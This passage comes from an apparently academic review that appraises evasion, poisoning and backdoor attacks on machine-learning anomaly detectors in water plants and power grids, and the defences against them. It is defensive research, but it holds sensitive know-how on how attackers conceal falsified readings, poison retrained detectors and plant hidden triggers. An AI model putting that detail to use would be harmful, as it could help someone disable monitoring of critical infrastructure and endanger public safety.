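In tests on the simpler PCA detector, attackers who worked with their own imitation of the models still caused between about a third and all of the harm that fully informed attackers did. However, attackers in these experiments adapted only to a fixed threshold, which the researchers set so that about 5 per cent of normal validation data exceeded it. They did not repeat the attacks at stricter or looser settings, so the results correspond to a single point on the horizontal axis of Urbina and colleagues' graph. A wrong diagnosis would also lead to physical damage only if nobody repaired the part.

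Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues likewise tested their adaptive attacker on Melbourne's pedestrian counters at a single false-positive rate. Xaviar and Ardakanian also used an adaptive attacker but reported no measure of harm.

Detector papers often omit adaptive attackers. Kreso and colleagues present their method as a defence against attacks that stay within normal process noise, and say its earlier alarm on one SWaT attack was "actively preventing physical damage". But the attack had been recorded years before, so an earlier alarm could not have changed its course. To support the claim, they would have to show how far the water level had moved by the time of each alarm and how much longer the plant could have tolerated the change. An attacker who knew their threshold could also have chosen a slower change, and the detection delay for an attack designed without that knowledge is little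 evidence of how much harm the slower change could do.

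## Whether altered data can be produced in time: from recorded datasets to an emulated plant

An attack that works on a recorded dataset may fail in a running plant because it takes too long to compute or needs readings that don't exist yet. With a recording, an attacker can spend any amount of time on each reading and can look ahead to the end of the dataset. In a plant, the next reading arrives after one sampling interval.

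### The timing test

At each time step, the attacker has to receive the true readings, compute the altered ones and deliver them before the detector uses them. With a sampling interval *T*, the condition is

$$t_{\text{receive}}+t_{\text{compute}}+t_{\text{deliver}}\le T$$

The computation therefore always has less than the full interval to run. A method that needs readings from several controllers can't start until the last reading arrives.

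Researchers may report computing speed as an average, a worst case or a batch throughput. Suppose a plant reads its sensors once per second, and a method takes 0.2 seconds for nine readings out of ten and 4 seconds for the tenth. The average is 0.58 seconds, which looks fast enough, but every tenth reading is late and, if the computer handles readings in order, delays those behind it. To judge whether the method keeps up, a reader needs the worst case, or at least the share of late readings.

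Batch throughput is the total time taken to alter a recording divided by the number of readings in it. If a computer alters 1,000 readings as one batch in 30 seconds, the throughput is 0.03 seconds per reading. But the first altered reading may not be available until the whole batch is finished, and a plant that produces one reading per second takes almost 17 minutes to produce 1,000.

### Computing times in the 2020 water-network study

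Erba and colleagues called an attack real-time if it computes the altered readings from the plant's current state in less than one sampling interval. They measured the computing time per time step on a laptop for an attacker who can alter every signal.

| Data | Sampling interval | White-box search, mean | Standard deviation | Learned model, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 15 minutes | 2.28 s | 2.46 s | 0.002 s | 0.005 s |
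| WADI | 1 second | 0.60 s | 0.41 s | 0.005 s | 0.002 s |

The learned model easily produces altered readings within the interval. On WADI it needs half a per cent of that time, leaving the rest for receiving and delivering the readings. Training took about 36 seconds for BATADAL and seven or eight minutes for WADI, but the attacker does this beforehand, so it doesn't count against the interval.

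The white-box search is also fast enough on BATADAL, where it takes 2.28 seconds, about 0.25% of the 15 minutes available. It took longer than on WADI, although BATADAL has about half as many signals. This may be because it reached its limit on attempts more often on BATADAL, where it was also less effective at hiding attacks.

WADI is the doubtful case. The search takes 0.60 seconds on average, which fits into the one-second sampling interval, but a time one standard deviation above the average is 1.01 seconds, which is too long. If the times were normally distributed, about one step in six would be late. They can't be exactly normal, because computing times are never negative, and the mean and standard deviation alone allow any share of late steps from none to slightly more than half. Erba and colleagues state only that the search stays below the sampling interval on average.

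The detector can still raise the alarm if the attacker alters the data too late at a few steps. In the earlier example, the detector has a threshold of 0.010, and the alteration lowers the anomaly's mean squared residual from 0.028 to 0.008. The detector averages over a window, so if one step in six still contains the true readings, the average is about 0.011 and the alarm sounds. In this example, the attacker can be late at one step in ten at most.

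An attacker could also stop the search at the deadline and use the best values found so far. This would weaken the concealment at the slow steps, and recall on WADI might rise above the 0.07 that the study reports for the search. The study doesn't report recall under a deadline. A faster computer would help, since the study used a laptop that was ordinary even in 2020.

The live test on the WADI testbed took readings every ten seconds, which leaves ample time for a search that takes 0.60 seconds on average. If the computing times were the same as on the recording, at most 0.2 per cent of the steps could have been late, however those times were distributed. The test therefore supports the search at ten-second intervals but not at the one-second interval of the WADI dataset.

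The paper's conclusion gives 5 milliseconds as the average time of the white-box search in the live test. But the table of computing times and the paper's description of the test both give that figure for the learned model. On WADI data, the white-box search took more than a hundred times as long.

### Four to six hours for a whole recording

Jia and colleagues needed four to six hours to alter the 449,909 time steps of the SWaT attack recording, or 32 to 48 milliseconds per step. They needed just as long for the 172,801 steps of WADI, or 83 to 125 milliseconds per step.

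These numbers are throughputs, so although they compare well with a one-second interval, they don't show how long a single reading would take if it arrived alone, or how much the time varied. The variation could be large, because the search for pump and valve states that satisfy the rule checker runs only on data that break a rule, and it repeats until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. It is also unclear whether the four to six hours include that search. If they do, an average over all steps mixes quick steps with slow ones.

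*On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Murillo and colleagues, 2024), a later review of such attacks, states that the 2021 study gives no details of the computing time. The 2021 study doesn't give the time per reading, but it does give the total for the batch. A faster computer wouldn't resolve the review's main objection to the 2021 method.

### Readings that don't exist yet

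On SWaT, the 2021 study's detector predicts the readings at time *t* from those of the previous 12 seconds:

$$\hat{x}_t=f(x_{t-12},\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To make the residual at time *t* small, the attacker alters the twelve earlier readings so that the prediction moves towards the actual value. The right changes depend on that value, which the plant measures only after the detector has already received all twelve readings.

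An attacker working on a recording can use any reading, because all of them are in the file. In a plant, as the 2024 review points out, the attacker would have to know the anomalous readings in advance or rewrite readings that the historian has already stored, which would leave the database inconsistent. Jia and colleagues sketch a live attack in which the readings first pass through a twelve-second window. If that means holding each reading back until the window is full, the readings would reach the controllers and the detector late, and the study didn't test the effect of this delay.

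The problem is more serious for some processes than others. If a tank's level rises at a steady 0.5 millimetres per second, an attacker could predict quite well that it will be about 6 millimetres higher in 12 seconds. They could not predict the sensor noise, and they would need a good model of the plant to predict how flows and pressures respond once the process is in an abnormal state. Zizzo and colleagues gave their attacker such a model, and sensor noise still caused all three of the attacker's failures.

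A method avoids the problem if it alters only the newest reading. The white-box search and the learned model from 2020 both work this way, and so does the 2023 white-box attack by Erba and Tippenhauer.

In 2024, Erba and colleagues checked nine published methods for such obstacles and found them in five. The 2021 noise attack and a 2020 attack by Niazazari and Livani, which turns a stretch of sensor data into an image, need future readings or altered past ones. The method of Zizzo and colleagues needs precise knowledge of how the plant will respond. In two methods from 2021, one by Anthi and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, attackers train an imitation of the detector on recordings that include anomalies. To collect those recordings, they would first have to disturb the plant and set off the alarm they hope to avoid.

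The four methods without an obstacle are replay and three from the reviewers' own group, which is a reason to read the verdicts with some care. However, a reader can check the argument about future readings against each method's equations. The objection to training on anomalies is less conclusive because it assumes that the attacker has no other source of anomalous data.

A result that fails this check can still be useful. The 2021 scores measure how sensitive the detector is to small changes in its input, but they don't establish what an attacker could do to it in a running plant. The check makes Kravchik and Shabtai's negative result somewhat stronger, because their attacker failed despite knowing the plant's future states.

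Researchers still test on finished recordings. Mustafa and colleagues did so in 2025, using the same type of algorithm as Anthi and colleagues. This suits their purpose, because a defender can prepare training samples long before deploying the detector, but the number of samples does not measure what an attacker could produce live.

### Twenty-five concealment runs on an emulated water network

For the 2024 study, Erba and colleagues built an emulated version of the BATADAL system to find out what happens when altered readings have to travel through a network. A simulation computes the water levels and flows, and emulated controllers exchange messages about them with a supervisory system, where the detector runs. The researchers simulated 51 weeks of normal operation, each with its own random demand, starting levels, message losses and delays. The detector was again an autoencoder, now with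 39 signals.

As in the 2020 study, the attacker disturbs the process and separately falsifies what the supervisory system receives. The researchers compared three kinds of concealment: replaying recorded values of selected signals, replaying entire recorded messages, and using the 2020 learned model on all signals. The table gives the detector's recall in all 25 runs.

| Anomaly | Signals replayed | No concealment | Values replayed | Messages replayed | Learned model |
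|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tank, pumps switched off | 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| | 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | – |
| Low tank, level falsified | 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| | 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| First tank overfilled, 31 hours | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First tank overfilled, 94 hours | 4 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |
| Second tank overfilled, 94 hours | 1 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.34 | – |
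| Second tank overfilled, 100 hours | 4 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Third tank overfilled, level falsified | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | – |
| Third tank overfilled, pumps switched on | 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | – |

The study mentions eight anomalies but lists seven, some of which the researchers caused in two ways. It reports eight recall values for unconcealed anomalies, which may explain the count. The runs with three replayed signals have no baseline of their own, so the table repeats the baseline for the same disturbance.

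Concealment usually had little effect. Recall fell in 17 of the 25 runs, but concealment removed more than half of the correct detections in only two. In four runs recall clearly rose, for example from 0.35 to 0.47 when the attacker replayed four signals. The cause is probably the same as in the 2020 study, where a few replayed signals contradicted the many that still carried current readings.

The 31-hour anomaly doesn't count, because the detector missed it even without concealment. It also did no harm in the simulation, where 31 hours was too short for the tank to overflow as the attacker intended.

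The largest relative drop in recall was accidental. When the attacker replayed whole messages for several signals at once, the communication software in the emulation reported errors, and some signals stayed at an old value instead of following the recording. The supervisory system then received a mixture of replayed and stale readings, which in one run reduced recall from 0.25 to 0.05. The false-positive rate was also 0.05, so the detector flagged anomalous steps no more often than normal ones.

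Comparing the two kinds of replay supports this explanation. With one signal, replaying values and replaying messages gave the same recall to within 0.01 in all six pairs. With three or four signals, replaying messages gave lower recall in all four pairs: 0.83 against 0.86 twice, 0.26 against 0.47, and 0.05 against 0.32. The two methods should deliver the same readings, so the stale values are the likely reason for the gap. Frozen readings had also completely defeated an autoencoder in Erba's earlier tests.

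An attacker couldn't count on this effect, though, because it arose from the way one piece of software handled unexpected messages. Other equipment might reject them or recover. Operators might also notice the communication errors, which the process detector doesn't monitor. Erba and colleagues suggest that future detectors could use both network and process data, and they published the traffic along with the readings for that purpose.

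The learned model did much worse than in 2020. It had removed about three quarters of the correct detections on the BATADAL recording, but in the emulation it removed 6 per cent in one run, 20 per cent in two and 56 per cent in another. The network may not be the only cause, because much else had changed, including the normal data and the detector's baseline. For the low-tank anomalies the false-positive rate was already 0.09, compared with 0.01 in 2020. Running the learned model on the same emulated readings offline would show how much of the loss is due to the network.

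The emulation also doesn't show whether an attacker can alter readings fast enough. For the learned model, the researchers changed the simulation so that it pauses until the attacker has received and altered all the readings of a time step, whereas a real tank keeps filling while the attacker computes. The emulation therefore tested whether the attacker could receive readings and deliver altered ones, but without a deadline. The 2020 live test had a deadline but only simulated the delivery, so neither experiment tested whether an attacker can receive, alter and deliver readings in time.

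### Slower and faster processes in electricity grids

Water plants are slow, so a deadline of one second or 15 minutes leaves ample time to produce altered data. Newer work on electricity covers a wider range of deadlines, although most of it measures the speed of detectors rather than attacks.

In one of the slower settings, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked a network that forecasts household electricity use from readings taken every minute. Their attacker uses only a rolling store of recent readings to decide at each step whether to alter the data, so the decision doesn't depend on future readings. It attacks fewer than 10 per cent of the steps. However, the alteration applies to the forecaster's input, a short window of readings, and the paper doesn't specify whether the attacker changes only the newest one. Changing the older ones would raise the same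 problem as in the 2021 study.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report no computing times, despite "real-time" in the title. A minute is probably more than enough to compute the altered data, but a reader can't confirm this. In the main result, the forecast error was up to 2.42 times as large as under an attack that doesn't choose its moments, but the comparison uses only the attacked steps. The attacker picks steps where the forecaster's range of likely values is unusually wide. A wide range normally indicates uncertainty, although the paper describes it as a sign of confidence. The errors at these steps might therefore have been larger than average without any attack.

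Generation control, which adjusts power stations to keep the grid's frequency steady, also leaves time for computation. *Glass-Box Deep Learning for FDIA Detection in Nonlinear Automatic Generation Control* (2025) reports that a detector of falsified measurements took an average of 0.153 seconds per sample over 4,000 samples. The control itself operates over tens of seconds to minutes.

Protection equipment, which disconnects a faulty line, has far less time, often only one or two cycles of the alternating current (about 16 to 34 milliseconds). *Latency-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Attack and Fault Classification* (Abukhousa, Zonouz and Meliopoulos, 2026) tests eight neural networks for this task. The networks read simulated currents and voltages 4,800 times per second, or once every 208 microseconds, and sort them into normal operation, faults and attacks.

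The paper gives two times for each network. The classification time, from the start of an event to the first reading the network labels correctly, was between 3 and 15 milliseconds. The inference latency, the average time the computer needs to produce one result, was between 57 and 89 milliseconds. Abukhousa and colleagues conclude that the classification time is short enough for protection but the inference latency is too long.

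The classification time also leaves out the delay from smoothing the output. The researchers averaged the output over one cycle centred on the current reading, so each decision needs 8.3 milliseconds of later readings. The causality problem therefore affects the defender too. An alarm could appear only after about 69 milliseconds (3.4 + 8.3 + 57.2) for the fastest network and about 101 for the slowest. That is four to six cycles after the event, although the abstract describes the response as taking less than one.

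One computer working through the readings in order would also fall behind at once, because at 57 milliseconds per result it could handle only 17 or 18 of the 4,800 readings that arrive each second. Computing time hardly depended on the size of the network (68 milliseconds with 36,000 parameters and 72 with 977,000), which suggests that most of it went on fixed overhead in the general-purpose cloud environment where the test ran. Better software might therefore close much of the gap.

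None of these grid studies timed a concealment attack, but the 2020 measurements give a rough idea of the difficulty. With a reading every 208 microseconds, the 5 milliseconds the learned model needed would span 24 sampling intervals, and the 0.60 seconds the white-box search needed would span almost 2,900. Both methods would have to be far faster to alter every reading. Replay requires no computation, so its only timing limit is how quickly the attacker can receive and deliver data. A replayed current would still have to stay consistent with the voltages the attacker leaves unchanged, or the detector could flag the mismatch.

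## Attacks on training data: tests of detectors that are retrained or supplied by others

Equipment wears and operators change settings, so a detector that is never retrained gradually stops matching the plant's normal behaviour. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which drift between two recordings from one testbed made a detector useless. Operators therefore retrain detectors on recent data, and some use detectors trained by a supplier. In both cases, someone who can alter the training data may be able to make the detector miss a later attack.

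### What a test of poisoning has to measure

When an attacker alters readings at run time, recall on the altered time steps measures the attack's effect. A poisoning attacker may instead corrupt training data weeks before the anomaly they want the detector to miss. A poisoning test therefore has to train the detector on the corrupted data and then run it on the anomaly. It should count only anomalies that the same detector catches when trained on clean data.

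The attacker's effort is measured by the number of corrupted samples and how far each one departs from normal data. The number should be reported with the size of the training set, because 100 corrupted samples matter far more among 1,000 than among a million. The time available to the attacker depends on the retraining schedule rather than the sampling interval. The slower of two methods in the 2022 study took up to 84 seconds per search step, and the researchers allowed 300 steps, so a search could take up to about seven hours. That is far too slow to alter readings that arrive every second, but fast enough to attack a detector that retrains once a week.

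The detector also has to keep working in the meantime. If it starts raising false alarms or missing attacks it used to catch, someone may inspect the training data. A complete test therefore measures the false-positive rate on normal data and the recall on anomalies other than the attacker's target.

### From ten attacks resisted to seven attacks hidden

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested an autoencoder that retrains on new plant data. As in their 2019 evasion study, the attacker falsifies a sensor whose readings reach both the controller and the detector. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. The detector learns only from data that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to shift its learned model of normal operation gradually.

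On artificial wave signals, the number of corrupted samples needed to hide an anomaly grew almost linearly with the size of the anomaly, and it also grew with the size of the training set. In one series of tests, poisoning could hide anomalies of at most a fifth of the wave's range, and hiding one that large took more corrupted samples than there were training samples. When the detector used short overlapping windows, as detectors in plants usually do, poisoning could not hide any significant anomaly that pushed the reading above its normal maximum.

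Kravchik and Shabtai then tested poisoning on ten recorded SWaT attacks with falsified sensor readings. Most of these readings were far outside the normal range, so they scaled the attacks down and looked for the largest version that poisoning could hide. They reported success for four attacks. For three of these, adding two related signals to the model made the poisoning fail. The fourth had needed no poisoned samples, because the detector missed the scaled-down attack anyway. With a lower threshold, the detector caught it, and poisoning failed to hide it.

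The conclusion that the detector resisted all ten attacks is based on this. The failed attempts used anomalies of 0.25 on readings scaled from 0 to 1. That is only slightly above the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, so the result was strong for this set-up.

The 2022 study largely reversed that finding. Kravchik and colleagues kept seven of the ten attacks but applied the same kinds of change to normal data instead of using the attack recording again, because the recording doesn't contain the true readings behind the falsified ones. They also varied how many time steps the autoencoder reconstructs at once. Poisoning hid all seven attacks in at least one setting. The table gives the average number of corrupted samples for the simpler method, with a threshold of 0.1 for attacks 3, 16 and 31 and 0.2 for the others.

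| SWaT attack | 2 time steps | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, level reading rises slowly | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7, level reading too high | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 16, level reading falls slowly | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 31, level reading too low | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| 32, level reading too high | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 33, level reading too high | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 36, level reading too low | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

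Longer windows and lower thresholds made poisoning harder. At a threshold of 0.2, one or two poisoning samples were enough to hide attacks 3 and 16 at every window length, because these gradual attacks left only small residuals even before poisoning. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be lowered to 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT. On artificial data, running two detectors with different window lengths also helped. Hiding one anomaly from both took 62 samples, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors separately.

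Poisoning probably failed in 2020 because of the test data. In the recorded attacks used that year, the plant had responded to the false readings, so other signals changed too. The simulated attacks used in 2022 differ from normal data only in the falsified sensor. The related signals can't explain the 2020 result, because the 2022 detector used the same four signals for attacks 33 and 36, with the same window length and threshold, and one or two poisoning samples were enough.

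The tests also retrained the detector after every sample. If a plant retrained weekly, the 39 samples for attack 31 would take nine months, and normal drift might undo their effect before then.

All these attackers knew the detector. To test how much that mattered, Kravchik and colleagues calculated poison for one training algorithm and used it on detectors trained with two others. They report that it still worked in 13 and 9 of 32 cases, or 40 and 28 per cent. Their detailed results show only 16 successes with the original algorithm, so the text apparently counts each one twice, and the correct rates would be 81 and 56 per cent. Poison made for the autoencoder never hid the anomaly from a convolutional network, although it reduced that network's residual by a similar amount.

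### Poisoning a plant that responds

Kravchik and colleagues also tested poisoning on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, in which the controllers react to every false reading. In four attacks, one falsified flow reading led the controllers to cause a safety shutdown. The simpler method needed 4 to 11 corrupted samples. Poisoning reduced the alarms from 276, 73 and 133 to none in three attacks and from 349 to 71 in the fourth, where the remaining alarms came just before the shutdown.

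Of the training-data experiments described here, only this one measures both stealth and physical impact. It also shows that the false readings used as poison disturb the plant, an effect that can't be observed in recorded data. In the attack for which the study gives figures, shutdowns became more frequent after poisoning at every attack strength, so an attacker might stop the plant before the detector had been poisoned enough to miss the attack. To avoid this, the researchers trained models to predict the plant's response and the risk of a shutdown, using between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack. An attacker without an accurate simulator could hardly collect such data, since each trial on the real plant might cause a shutdown.

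### Does the poisoned detector still detect anything else?

Both studies count poisoning as a success if neither the target attack nor a set of normal data raises an alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm would meet both conditions, so the test also needs to check whether the detector still detects other attacks.

Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) ran part of that test in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, using code and data from the 2021 conference version of the poisoning study. They poisoned the detector for each of the seven SWaT attacks in turn and ran it on the other six. It raised no alarm in 26 of the 42 combinations and flagged the entire attack in the other 16. Twelve of the 26 misses were on the two gradual attacks, which were easy to miss even before the poisoning. Excluding those 12 combinations, the detector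 missed 14 of 30.

Walita and colleagues see the 16 failures as a weakness of poisoning, because the attacker has to know in advance which anomaly to hide. The misses are also a problem for the attacker, because three of the seven poisoned detectors missed all six other attacks, and an operator would notice this by running each retrained detector on a few known attacks. Walita and colleagues also tried to reproduce the poisoning on BATADAL but could not get comparable results.

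### Hidden triggers in supplied detectors

A backdoor, or hidden trigger, is a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that the detector treats readings containing it as normal. During the attack, the attacker includes the same pattern in the reported readings. The attacker doesn't have to know beforehand which anomaly to hide. The method suits someone inside the plant or a supplier who trains the detector.

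Walita and colleagues built five variants against an autoencoder for BATADAL. One puts the trigger in sensor readings, and the other four use a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in normal operation. They compared these four on the 14 BATADAL attacks. The table's first two columns cover ordinary test data without a trigger. The last column gives the mean over the 14 attacks with the trigger present, except for the clean detector, which was tested without one.

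| Detector | Accuracy, no trigger | Recall, no trigger | Mean recall, 14 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 0.936 | 0.597 | 0.58 |
| Tampered samples added | 0.918 | 0.460 | 0.45 |
| Existing samples altered | 0.920 | 0.467 | 0.48 |
| Optimised trigger | 0.919 | 0.465 | 0.19 |
| Trigger limited to one controller | 0.920 | 0.480 | 0.52 |

The best variant lowered mean recall by 0.39, to 0.19. Walita and colleagues sometimes call these figures accuracies. Accuracy and recall are equal in this test because every time step is anomalous.

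On the ordinary test data, the tampering reduced recall from 0.597 to between 0.46 and 0.48, so the detector lost about a fifth of its correct detections even without a trigger. Accuracy is misleading here, as it was in the 2021 noise study, because it fell by less than 0.02. An operator who had measured the clean detector would notice the loss of recall, but one who received only the tampered version would have no baseline for comparison.

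For three of the four triggers in the table, recall with the trigger was about the same as without it, or slightly higher. The tampering seems to have weakened the detector in general, and these triggers added little or nothing. Only the optimised trigger clearly lowered recall further. The comparison is approximate because one column averages over time steps and the other over attacks, and because Walita and colleagues reported the best results they observed.

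Even the best variant had uneven results across attacks and training runs. Recall fell to zero on two attacks but stayed above 0.8 on two others. The clean detector flagged 99.9 per cent of a separate set of anomalous steps. On that set, recall fell to 0.30 in the best single run, but was between 0.44 and 0.55 in ten repeated runs. The 0.477 reduction given in the abstract appears to come from this set and not from the 14 attacks.

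The test didn't include a rule checker, which might well have caught these triggers. The twelve pumps and valves each have two states, which makes 4,096 combinations, and only 88 of them occur in the training data. A checker that allowed only those 88, using a list compiled from data the supplier never handled, would expose every trigger of this kind, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever the plant entered a new but legitimate combination.

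### Attack data that end up in the training set by mistake

Training data can also be corrupted by accident. An export from the historian may include an attack period because a label is missing or the times are misaligned. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tests eleven detectors trained on SWaT data with three kinds of contamination. The researchers added randomly chosen attack readings, the attack readings closest to the normal average, or random noise on some of the normal readings. The corrupted samples amounted to 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the clean training data. The researchers ran each combination three times and tested on clean data.

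| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training | Largest fall | F1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training data | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby training data | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one reading | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
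| Nearest neighbours | Distance to nearby training data | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| SVM | Boundary around the training data | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Linear reconstruction | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a reading from the rest | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

The detectors that did best after clean training were often the most fragile. When random attack readings made up 1 per cent of the training data, the angle-based detector's F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.31 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44. The three detectors that rely on nearby training data ended up no better than an alarm that is always on, which would have an F1 of about 0.22 on these data. Random noise had little effect on any detector.

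A detector that compares each reading with similar training data can accept an attack reading once the training set contains one like it. The way the researchers divided the data probably exaggerated this effect. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they assigned individual readings to training and test data at random. One per cent of the training data is about 2,800 readings, or one in twenty of all recorded attack readings. Many attack readings in the test data therefore had a near copy in the contaminated training set, recorded seconds or minutes apart. The result applies to a plant that faces the same attack again and may not hold for a new attack.

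The way the researchers set the threshold probably made the damage look smaller. After each contamination, they chose a new threshold that gave the best F1 on clean, labelled data that included attacks. An operator without such data might set the threshold from the training residuals, and attack readings in the training data could then raise it.

### Physical checks on shared training data

In federated learning, several plants train one detector without sharing their data. Each plant trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. The server can't check whether a plant trained on false data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* proposes that each plant first prove that its training data satisfy a set of physical relations. The plant would do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that doesn't disclose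 the data.

In the main test, three of ten plants were malicious and knew the checks. They trained on attack data labelled as normal and could adjust these data to satisfy the relations. With nine relations, the check prevented 78 per cent of the recall loss on the targeted attacks, averaged over five ways of combining the updates. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 57 to 97 per cent, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain even after 20 repetitions. Four of seven existing defences, which examine only the model changes, let through between 73 and 100 per cent of updates based on physically impossible data.

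The check rejected none of 25 sets of honest data from SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. If these sets were independent, the true rejection rate for honest data could still be as high as about 11 per cent. On SWaT and BATADAL, the check rejected every fabrication that broke relations between signals, but the study doesn't claim the same for WADI.

Coverage depends on the plant's meters. For a tank with cross-section *A* and level *L*, conservation of mass requires

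$$A\,\frac{dL}{dt}=\sum Q_{\text{in}}-\sum Q_{\text{out}}$$

where *Q* stands for the flows in and out. Suppose water flows in fast enough to raise the level by 0.5 millimetres per second, the outlet is closed, and the reported level stays constant. If the plant has meters on both pipes, the equation exposes the false level within seconds. Without an outlet meter, the constant level could be genuine, because an equal amount of water might be flowing out. The check could then rule out only a level that rises faster than the inflow allows.

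Checking more relations therefore helps, but only where the plant has the measurements they require. On SWaT, five relations detected 12 of 35 recorded attacks and nine detected 20. The other 15 attacks violated none of the nine relations, so a malicious plant could use data from them without failing the check. Adding meters would not be enough to solve this problem, because the check can show that data are false but not that the plant was operating normally. A tank that overflows because someone left a valve open still obeys conservation of mass, so accurate readings of the overflow would satisfy the equation.

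The guarantee also assumes that a plant trains on the data it submitted for checking. It does not cover a malicious plant that submits genuine data and then trains on different data.

### Why resistance to accidents and resistance to attackers differ

A test of accidental contamination can average over random samples because the contamination doesn't depend on the detector. For deliberate poisoning, the relevant result is the worst case, because an attacker chooses samples for their effect on a particular detector. The two results can differ widely. For example, PCA lost at most 0.05 of F1 in the contamination study, but that study also cites earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues, outside industrial control, in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors in particular.

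The contamination study's results with targeted samples are weak evidence of how a detector would fare against such an attacker. The researchers chose the samples by their distance from the normal average, without reference to any detector, and in small amounts they often did less harm than random attack readings. Resistance to random noise is even weaker evidence, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of samples, whereas the poison in the studies by Kravchik and his co-authors always pushes the model in the same direction.

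Resistance to an attacker doesn't guarantee resistance to accidents either. The 2020 detector excluded data that had raised an alarm from its training, and the attacker could falsify only certain sensors. Neither limit applies if someone mislabels an archive, for example by exporting the wrong dates. Whole attack periods then enter the training set, with every signal affected and no detector to screen them.
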